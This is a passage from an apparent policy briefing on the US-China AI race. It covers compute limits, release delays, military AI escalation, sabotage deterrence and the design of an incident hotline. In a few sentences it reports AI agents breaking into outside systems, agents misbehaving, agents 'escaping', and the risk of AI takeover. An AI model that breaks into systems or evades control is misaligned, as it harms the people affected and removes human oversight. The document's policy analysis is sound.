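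The US keeps some lead in every case, though a lead of 1.6 months is well within the error of any measurement. The leads in the last row are shorter because both countries make the same progress in half the time. Each month of lead then represents twice as much progress, so the leader may be no less secure, but it has less time to react.

The assumption that distillation always removes half the lead is optimistic. It makes sense if distilling a model that is only slightly ahead yields little. If distillation instead removes a fixed 6.5 months, quartering American compute would eliminate the lead in the first row.

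The compute limits that AI Futures Project proposes are also much tighter than a single halving. Its forecasters assume that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, for a total of 10 percent. If companies now use half their compute for development, that is a fivefold cut, which by the same calculation would leave a lead of 2.7 months. ChinaTalk's analyst expects such limits to use up a chunk of the lead but not all of it. That is plausible for moderate limits but much less certain for severe ones.

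Parrack (2026) is more optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. He estimates that the US has nine times as much compute as China and argues that this matters more than a lead of a few months. He also estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which implies that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. On these figures, the American company could give up about 70 percent of its research compute and still work as fast as the Chinese one.

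Parrack's figures don't fit easily with the others. China's estimated share of the world's chips implies a national advantage of at most six to one. A ratio of 3.5 between companies would give a lead of only about three months after distillation, less than half of what testers observe. Either that ratio is too low or American companies also have better methods. If their methods are better, cutting compute could set them back more than the table suggests, because companies that run fewer experiments improve their methods more slowly, and the setback would grow every month.

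#### Delayed releases

Chinese developers can distil only the models they can access. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have six months' less progress to learn from.

ChinaTalk's analyst estimates that the true American lead is nine months. This is the seven-month gap between released models plus the two months that American companies already hold back their best models. The next table shows the eventual effect of a six-month delay.

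| How far Chinese progress depends on American releases | Gap between released models | True American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 7 months | 15 months |
| By half | 4 months | 12 months |
| Not at all | 1 month | 9 months |

In this calculation, the delay never shortens the true lead, but it could leave Chinese models almost as good as any American model the public can use. Criminals choose among the models they can get, so the delay would protect people from criminal use of American models more than of Chinese ones. In the first few months, the gap in test scores would narrow in all three cases, because Chinese developers would still be learning from the last American releases. Officials who didn't expect this might panic and abandon the policy.

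American companies would also lose revenue, which pays for their compute. The analyst thinks this money would not necessarily go to Chinese companies, but there is some evidence that customers do switch. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that American models' share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, fell from around 70 percent to about 30 percent in a year. Low prices explain much of that drop, and text volume is a poor measure of revenue because American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

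### What could go wrong with the estimates

So far there are only indirect estimates of s. mtslive's *America First* made an early case in August that the US could slow global progress by itself, but acknowledged that the argument was speculative and rested mainly on a few tweets. It suggested measuring how much of each new foreign model depends on the public abilities of American ones, which would be very useful.

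The reported delays at Zhipu (Z.ai) and Moonshot are some of the best evidence that Chinese developers depend on American models and chips. But these developers also adapt. While GLM-5.5 was running late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, the company says a new design lets this model match others about three to four times its size. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to its own architectural changes. Both companies have an interest in looking independent, but American developers could not safely assume that Chinese dependence on American technology would stay the same through a slowdown lasting years.

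Chinese companies also depend on American ones for ideas about what to build, not just for outputs to copy. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had never launched ChatGPT. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it learned to do original work. An American slowdown might therefore leave Chinese companies less sure what to build next, but it might also push them to work that out for themselves.

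If AI begins to improve itself, even a small lead could be decisive, and so too valuable to give up for the sake of caution. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* calls a race with such an irreversible finish "definite". But people are also most likely to lose control of AI in this situation, so the prospect of self-improvement is a reason for caution as well as speed. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the US would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

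Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its companies' compute. He estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, so four such Chinese companies would together have slightly more than the American company. American companies might find it harder to pool their compute, since competition law could prevent them from working together.

The risk that China steals American models weakens the case for racing more than the case for slowing down. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so China could steal superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. Parrack agrees that nobody can rely on the American lead until security improves. A slowdown would help with this only if companies used the extra time to improve security. Delaying release would also give spies longer to steal a valuable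 model before it came out.

The US could not get back the time it lost by slowing down. AI Futures Project responds that the US could speed up again if China was about to take the lead. American companies could quickly move chips from serving customers to training, but they would still lack the results of the experiments they had skipped. Officials might also be late to notice that China was catching up, because outsiders know little about unreleased Chinese models. It would be safer to decide in advance to speed up when the US lead shrinks to perhaps three months than to wait until China has drawn level.

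### Whether any lead would feel large enough

On a recent visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the US should widen its lead first, and would then feel more comfortable slowing down. She asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded that in practice the answer was always "the larger, the better". Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

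Qian thinks the benchmarks fail to reassure because people keep adding other Chinese strengths to the comparison. Three of these are inputs to AI: talent, electricity and data.

On talent, she points out that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. That figure covers only people who had already left China. Leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Her main point is that researchers don't move in large enough numbers to change the frontier during a slowdown of a year or so.

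China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more electricity can't make up for a lack of chips. Electricity could matter more over a longer period. The Brussels Times reports that local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 American data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and expects China to be able to connect data centres to the grid without political opposition.

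China's supposed advantage in data rests mostly on its government's access to surveillance records and other raw information. Raw data is most useful in the first stage of training. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that this stage used 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to use 7 percent in late 2026.

She gives similar treatment to China's success in selling AI, spreading it through the economy and getting people to use its open models. Chinese companies may succeed at all three without getting closer to the frontier.

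Qian is right that these strengths are poor reasons to expect China to overtake the US during a short slowdown. Officials may still have reasons besides anxiety to want a larger lead, since estimates of the current one are uncertain and the stakes are high. But if they insist on the largest possible lead, they will never slow down, because the lead could always be larger. An adviser can avoid this by asking them how many months of lead would be enough and which test would measure it.

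In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei gives China as one reason to reject a pause, but he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Someone who would refuse to slow down even if China agreed to do the same is not really relying on the China argument.

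### Trading some of the lead for safety

In a hypothetical example from AI Futures Project, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and a careful slowdown cuts this to 40 percent while the US stays ahead. The forecasters chose these numbers for illustration and are very unsure of the real ones.

Their example can be extended to include the danger of losing the lead. Let p be the extra chance that the slowdown lets China get ahead, and suppose that this would be as bad as a takeover. Slowing down is the better choice as long as

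0.40 + 0.60p < 0.75,

which means that p must be below 58 percent. Now suppose instead that the risk of takeover is 5 percent at full speed and 3 percent with a slowdown. Slowing down is then better only if p is below about 2 percent. Two people who agree about China can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about misalignment.

Amodei thinks that slowing down by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if the time is used well, because researchers can learn how advanced AI goes wrong by studying today's models, whereas the models of 2023 were too weak for this. Parrack adds that careful companies may lose little speed, since they may avoid other delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations that its agents misbehaved.

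The case against slowing down is that the US would certainly give up part of its lead, while the safety gains might never come. Companies could use the time badly, or give evaluators too little access to tell how they used it. Thezvi reports that the evaluators now working inside AI companies don't have the full employee-like access the companies promised. If China did move ahead, the leading models could be ones that anyone can download and that have few safeguards. A slowdown would also postpone medical and economic benefits for everyone.

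Timing also matters, because any lead the US uses up by slowing down now won't be available later. AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to start now. Months gained later are probably worth more, since the danger will be greater and more capable AI could help with safety research. But a government that waits may change its mind or fail to recognise when to act. They all favour trying moderate limits immediately, which would have little downside and show whether the rules work.

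### Choosing between racing, pacing alone and pacing by agreement

If China slowed down too, the US could be more careful without giving up its lead, but China seems unlikely to do so for now. The Brussels Times argues that Beijing has good reasons to refuse, because a slowdown would limit China's progress just as its energy advantages were starting to matter. It also notes that Amodei's plan would keep the US ahead. Singer thinks China's refusal reflects the current state of relations and may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

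A mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute supports Singer's view of what would change Beijing's mind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes one of the model's outcomes, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, this ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. Agreement also becomes harder as the prize for winning grows, so remarks like Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", which Kumari reports, make agreement less likely. The model suggests that sharing evidence of accidents could do more to get China to reciprocate than tightening chip controls, though it doesn't show how Beijing will behave.

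In the decision table, "race" means developing AI at full speed under ordinary safety rules. A lead is long if at least three months of it would remain after the planned slowdown, allowing for the slowdown's effect on China. Misalignment risk is high if slowing down would cut the chance of disaster by at least ten percentage points. The chance of reciprocity is high if China would probably slow down too and the US could check that it had.

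| Lead | Misalignment risk | Chance of reciprocity | Best choice | Belief that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | High | High | Pace by agreement, and start alone while negotiating | Whether each side could catch the other cheating |
| Long | High | Low | Pace alone | How much an American slowdown also slows China |
| Long | Low | High | Pace by agreement, with light limits | Whether less misuse and a lower risk of war are worth the delay |
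| Long | Low | Low | Race | Whether the misalignment risk is really low |
| Short | High | High | Pace by agreement | Whether the US would discover cheating before it lost the lead |
| Short | High | Low | Pace alone, briefly | Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than a misaligned American AI |
| Short | Low | High | Race, unless the checks are very reliable | How quickly a cheater could get ahead |
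| Short | Low | Low | Race | How much harm a Chinese lead would do |

In early December 2026, China is unlikely to reciprocate if the West slows down, and a lead of about seven months is long enough for moderate limits but not for severe ones. The West must therefore choose between racing and slowing down alone, and the right choice depends on how high misalignment risk is. It is hard to be confident that this risk is low after a summer in which agents from several American companies broke into outside systems. In the illustrative calculation, halving the compute used for development would shorten the lead by less than two months, which is a reasonable loss to accept for somebody who is unsure about the risk.

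## Assessing the risk of war from military AI and from the race

The choice between racing and slowing down also affects the chance of war between the US and China. AI could contribute to a war in two ways, which need separate estimates. Armed forces that rely on AI could blunder into a conflict or escalate one, even if neither government cared who had the best models. A government could also start a war because it feared its rival's lead in AI, even if its own weapons didn't use it. Limits on autonomous weapons would do little to reduce that fear, and armed drones could still be deployed in the Taiwan Strait if frontier development slowed.

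### What the two armed forces are doing

Chinese military writers use the term "intelligentized" warfare for combat in which AI helps find targets, plan operations and direct forces. Much of the appeal is speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) cites a Chinese officer who expected combat to become too fast for the human brain, so that commanders would have to leave most decisions to machines.

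Such writing is good evidence of what PLA officers hope for or fear, but not of what they can do. According to China Military Online's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), defence ministry spokesperson Chen Xi said on 26 November that China never engages in an arms race with any country. He also said the air force would devote part of its display at December's Zhuhai air show to uncrewed combat.

US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The command does not exist yet, despite that headline. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* reports that Congress must approve it and that the target date is 1 October 2027. The command would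 cover drones, AI, and command and control systems, and would have some of the powers of a military service. In the meantime, Project Agincourt will pair military operators with entrepreneurs and move decisions about equipment closer to frontline units, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Taiwan is arming itself in a similar way. A reporter at the Chinese briefing cited Taiwanese plans to build 1,320 explosive uncrewed boats by the end of 2031.

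### How AI could escalate a crisis

If Chinese software can choose targets in minutes, an American commander who takes an hour to confirm a warning may lose ships before deciding what to do. The commander will want faster software too, which leaves the Chinese side less time to decide.

False alarms are more dangerous when there is less time to assess them. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles.

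A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose that on any day of a crisis the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks but also gives a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet days. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%.

An officer who has heard that the system is 99 percent accurate may trust it far too readily. If both countries have such a system, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 30-day crisis is about 45 percent. With an hour to check, human reviewers might catch 90 percent of false alarms, which would leave a 6 percent chance that at least one gets past them. If faster weapons give them only five minutes and they catch half, that chance rises to 26 percent. A false alarm that gets past reviewers would not necessarily start a war,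 but human review achieves little if the reviewers have no time to check.

Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. He also says there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, so nobody can estimate this danger well.

AI could also reduce the risk of war. Better analysis of sensor data could prevent some false alarms, and a government has less reason to retaliate when it loses a drone than when it loses a crew. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, Trump called off a strike that he said would have killed 150 people, because he thought it was disproportionate. But governments may also send drones where they would not risk a pilot, which would lead to more encounters between rival forces.

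War games provide some evidence about machine judgement. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states against each other in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in the same fictional US–China crisis. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so the models were poor stand-ins for real people.

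Both results are reasons not to let a language model make the decisions in a crisis. They are much weaker evidence about the more likely arrangement, in which officers take advice from a model and are accountable for the consequences.

### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese leaders have reached two understandings about human control of military decisions. Joe Biden and Xi reached the first in Lima on 16 November 2024. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. Bessent described the second in a television interview the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

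The table quotes the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
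|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | Leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaders said it was necessary to "maintain human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and it should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

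In 2024 the American and Chinese governments published nearly identical commitments to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The commitments do not cover the warning systems that inform that decision, so a president could still personally decide to use nuclear weapons because of an AI system's false alarm. According to the American readout, the leaders also agreed to develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner", but this wording does not prohibit anything specific.

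The 2026 understanding is broader but much less certain. Bessent's wording shifted within a single interview. He first referred to "any military decisions", and a rule that broad would cover a drone's choice of target. He later said that no major operation should be "launched" without a human being involved, which would let a commander start an operation and leave machines to choose the targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "control".

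The Chinese statement does not mention military use. Xi had already called for human control over AI at the White House in September, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), so his words in Shenzhen are compatible with a new military commitment but are not evidence of one. That same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that does not mention AI, although it would have been a natural place for a rule on military AI. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises talks on reducing nuclear risks.

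The Shenzhen understanding has no joint text, and VOA reports that it was not in any written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, the governments still have to decide which operations count as major, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but the phrase adds no detail.

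An adviser should therefore treat the 2024 understanding as a shared political statement and the 2026 one as an American account of a conversation. Bessent presented the 2026 understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip and had reason to make it sound firm, though he probably did not invent it.

Ordinary military contacts may do more to prevent an accidental clash. Global Times (2026) reports that the two armed forces' crisis communication group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Later that month, officers meeting in Shanghai reviewed how well the two sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Extending those rules to uncrewed craft would be a modest but clearly useful step. In September, the presidents agreed to set up an incident channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), which could help if an AI system caused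 an incident neither government intended.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Human control of weapons would not reassure a government that expected its rival to dominate the world through superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, propose managing that fear through deterrence. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

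As Hatz summarises the logic, each power's AI infrastructure is vulnerable to attack, which could deter both from trying to dominate through superintelligence. A government that saw its rival getting close might first hack the project to spoil its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or, at worst, bomb the data centre. If both governments expected this, neither would have much reason to seek dominance.

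For this to work, each government must be able to see how far its rival has got. Nuclear tests are hard to hide, but AI progress is digital and hard to detect. A government could notice a dangerous project too late, or mistake an ordinary data centre for one.

Sabotage must also be a credible threat. A developer can keep copies of its weights and move work to other data centres, so an attack might gain only weeks. Let q be the chance that the rival's project will succeed, r the share of that chance that sabotage would remove, and w the chance that sabotage leads to war. If war and domination by the rival would be equally bad, sabotage makes sense only when

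q × r > w.

If q is 10 percent and sabotage would halve it, the attacker can accept at most a 5 percent chance of war. A quiet hack might stay within that limit, but a missile strike almost certainly would not. If q is 80 percent, the attacker could accept up to a 40 percent chance of war. The threat of sabotage is therefore most credible when the government making it is frightened enough to risk a war.

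Finally, both sides must be able to keep the conflict limited. The victim has to recognise that an attack on a data centre is meant to stop one project, not to start a war. This is difficult if the same building also serves hospitals or the armed forces. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a frightened government could mistake a failure for sabotage.

Critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that governments can meet these conditions. Hatz also describes an opposing proposal by Baum and colleagues, in which AI powers coexist peacefully because each threatens to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. A convincing threat of retaliation would make threats of sabotage less credible.

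Defenders of MAIM can reply that frightened governments will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to plan for it, for instance by building data centres far from cities. That is sensible, but MAIM is more useful as a warning of what governments might do than as a reason to feel safe. For now the danger seems low, since Chinese models have repeatedly matched American ones within months and neither government is acting as if the other were about to gain a decisive advantage.

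### Taiwan as a flashpoint

A war between the US and China would most likely begin over Taiwan, which China regards as its territory. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said the US does not support Taiwanese independence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Taiwan* reports that after the May summit, a $14 billion sale of American weapons to the island was pending, and Trump said he had made "no commitment either way".

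Military activity around Taiwan creates many opportunities for false alarms. At the 26 November briefing, a reporter asked about the deployment of more than 100 Chinese naval and coastguard ships in the western Pacific, which an American think tank considered an unannounced rehearsal for isolating Taiwan. Chen defended such training as legitimate. Philstar's *China slams PH-Australia defense pact, calls Japan 'destroyer' of regional peace* (2026) describes a Japanese defence institute's warning that China could also attack Taiwan from the south if it could blockade the Bashi Channel, between Taiwan and the Philippines, and control the air and sea south of the island.

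Taiwan's chip factories probably make war somewhat less likely at present. Fighting would almost certainly stop production, which would hurt the whole world economy, including China's. China would gain little by capturing the factories, because they need foreign machines, materials and engineers to keep running.

The race could weaken this restraint. Export controls already deny China most of TSMC's best AI chips, while Nvidia depends on TSMC to make its chips, so a halt in production would set American AI back further than Chinese AI. If Beijing believed that the US was about to gain a decisive advantage, it could use a blockade of Taiwan to sabotage American AI on a very large scale. But a blockade would do little to stop a project that was nearly finished, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. As TSMC's plants in Arizona grow, the US will also have less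 to lose in Taiwan, and Beijing may doubt that the US would fight to defend it.

China's claim to Taiwan is far older than the AI industry, so chips are unlikely to be its main reason for an attack and matter more for the timing.

### What should change an adviser's estimate

It helps to estimate the risk of war without AI first, then ask what AI adds. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious crisis is 5 percent a year and the chance that such a crisis becomes a war is 10 percent. The risk of war is then 0.5 percent a year. If military AI raised the chance of escalation to 14 percent, the yearly risk would be 0.7 percent. If fear of a rival's lead also doubled the chance of a crisis, the risk would be 1.4 percent. Estimating the two chances separately shows which one a piece of news should change.

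| Observation | Change to the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A joint text defines "major" operations and covers warning systems | Lower w | Commanders on both sides would know which decisions people must make |
| The armed forces' encounter rules are extended to uncrewed craft | Lower c and w slightly | Fewer collisions, and less confusion after one |
| Either side lets weapons near Taiwan fire without human approval | Raise w | A software error could kill people before anyone could stop it |
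| AI research speeds up so much that one country's lead grows quickly | Raise c | The rival may think it must act soon or never |
| A government blames its rival for sabotaging a data centre | Raise c and w | Each side may expect further attacks |
| China stops ships carrying chips from Taiwan | Raise c sharply | This would already be a crisis |
| Leaders repeat that humans should control AI | Almost none | They have said so since 2024 without defining it |

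The Autonomous Warfare Command's rules on when a weapon may act without approval will matter more to the estimate than its founding, which should not change it much by itself. An earlier sign of American thinking may come from Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare due to report on 28 January 2027. Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich are leading the study.

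## Choosing what to discuss with China, and through whom

Trump and Xi can agree in a sentence that humans should control AI, but other people have to work out what that means. By early December 2026, US and Chinese officials had held only two rounds of AI talks that both governments acknowledge, 28 months apart. Because they meet so rarely, it matters which subjects they discuss and which ones scientists or other governments could handle better.

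### The official record

The first round of talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from Biden's White House and State Department met a Chinese team led by the head of the foreign ministry's North America department. The Americans wanted to discuss risk and misuse, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American restrictions. Neither side announced a second round, and by the autumn the American election gave both a reason to wait.

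The mismatch has continued since Biden left office. When Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent spoke by video on 6 November 2026, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) does not mention AI.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The talks took place four months later. Beforehand, the American side wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026).

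He and Bessent met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. They talked for about eight hours, but they also had to discuss a trade truce, rare earths and farm purchases, so AI can have taken up only part of that time. Xi's state visit to Washington followed that week. The table compares the official accounts.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions and pressure; called for the UN to be the main channel |
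| New York, 20 September 2026 | "Very successful"; the US proposed a way to notify each other of incidents such as security threats | First AI dialogue between He and Bessent, held within the trade consultations |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meeting next by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents |

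The 2026 entries come from Gulf News' *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, a Commerce Ministry briefing carried by CCTV News, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House announced that both sides would call the technology super intelligence, but Xinhua continued to call it AI.

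Neither president has shown much interest in going further. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*, 2026). Four days later, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China was willing to keep talking to Washington but that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

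### The missing round of 27 November

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round was due on 27 November. By 6 December there was no public sign, in English or Chinese, that it had taken place.

That does not prove anyone cancelled it. Technical talks can happen quietly, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that there had been some, with nothing to announce, and called the matter "still a work in progress" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). But Beijing usually publicises its meetings with Washington. It announced the first farm talks under the new Board of Trade the day after they ended on 24 November (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, called for closer coordination on AI safety,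 but United Daily News does not report him mentioning a round held the week before.

A postponement is therefore more likely than a secret meeting. The chance that a formal round took place on or near the planned date is perhaps one in four. Beijing had an obvious reason to delay. The American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, and five days later Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies, one of them linked to Alibaba, as Caixin reported. But neither government has given a reason, and Washington could have been the one that delayed.

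The plans for the round still show where the two sides overlap, though only incident reporting was plainly on both sides' lists. Besides testing methods and the incident channel, Bessent's list included ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese wish list comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account of the state broadcaster that had spoken to people involved in the negotiations. The post proposed that the governments define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, settle the rules for reporting incidents, and let more countries take part.

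The next opportunity is the G20 summit on 14–15 December at Doral, near Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time since May (Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*). Rubio expects AI to come up at the G20, but the summit is unlikely to produce a detailed text. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that the US had hollowed out the summit's agenda. Anything new on AI will probably come from the two presidents. A date for the next round and the names of the offices at each end of the incident channel would be more useful than another statement about human control.

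### Designing the incident channel

So far the channel has only been promised. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what the governments would tell each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

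The definition of an incident has to exclude most of what goes wrong. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents, and people would soon stop reading a channel that carried every such case. If it carried only proven catastrophes, the warnings would come too late. A workable test might be whether an AI system, or an attack using one, has reached or could reach computers in the other country, and either nobody is sure it has been stopped or the victim could mistake it for an attack by a government. The theft of a model that could help make a biological weapon might also count. A high score on a test of dangerous abilities should not count, because reporting it would reveal how far a country's developers had progressed.

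Staffing is the part most likely to go wrong. Bessent and He run the dialogue, but finance ministries don't have staff on duty overnight to handle cyber emergencies. In the US, CISA, the cyber defence agency, could answer at any hour, with CAISI's testers on call. Its natural counterpart is China's national computer emergency team, which works under the CAC. Staff on both sides need permission to acknowledge a message without asking a minister first.

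The first message about an AI emergency should be a short form that both sides have agreed in advance. It would give the time, the kind of system affected, what the AI is doing, whether anyone has contained it, and technical markers (such as network addresses and file fingerprints) that let defenders recognise and block it. It need not include model weights, prompts or attack code. The equipment used to send it should be separate from ordinary government networks and should authenticate each message, since an AI capable of causing the emergency may also be able to read or forge the warnings.

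Then there is the question of why a government would own up. Suppose that reporting an accident brings help worth B and costs C in embarrassment and possible sanctions. If the government stays silent, the other side may trace the accident anyway, with probability d, and do it extra damage H for having hidden it. Reporting makes sense when

B + dH > C.

With invented values of B = 1, H = 10 and C = 4, a government reports only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 30 percent. If both sides promise not to punish an accident that the other reports promptly, and this halves C, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Yuyuan Tantian wants consequences for failing to report. A penalty for not reporting would raise H and encourage reports, but a penalty for the accident itself would raise C and discourage them.

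### Older hotlines and unanswered calls

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader. The hotline used teleprinters because written text gives people time to translate and think. A 1971 agreement between the two countries is a closer model for AI. It committed each side to notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The word "unexplained" would be useful in an AI agreement too, since a company may know that its AI agents have escaped long before it knows why. Since 1988 the two countries have also run round-the-clock centres that exchange routine notifications, so the staff are used to the equipment before a crisis.

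The record with China is worse. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, complained that the few times Americans had used a hotline to China, it rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 the US shot down a Chinese balloon, and Beijing refused a call from the American defence secretary.

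These failures were political rather than technical. Chinese officials often cannot speak until the leadership has agreed on a position, and Beijing also uses silence to show displeasure. An AI channel that started with a call between ministers would have both problems. Technicians who may send only agreed facts need less approval from their superiors, and a side that refused a list of dangerous network addresses would mostly hurt itself.

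Channels also benefit from regular use. The November talks in Shanghai on encounters at sea and in the air ended with an agreed agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The new chip rule took effect during those talks and did not stop them. This is encouraging but does not guarantee that the talks will continue, because Beijing suspended them in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. New agreements come slowly even in this well-established field. The two militaries have still not finished an accident-prevention memorandum that Beijing revealed in September, partly because American officials disagree among themselves (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

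For AI, the two sides could exchange a test message every day and run a mock incident every few months. If a test went unanswered, both sides would at least know before they needed the channel that it wasn't working.

### One incident, worked through

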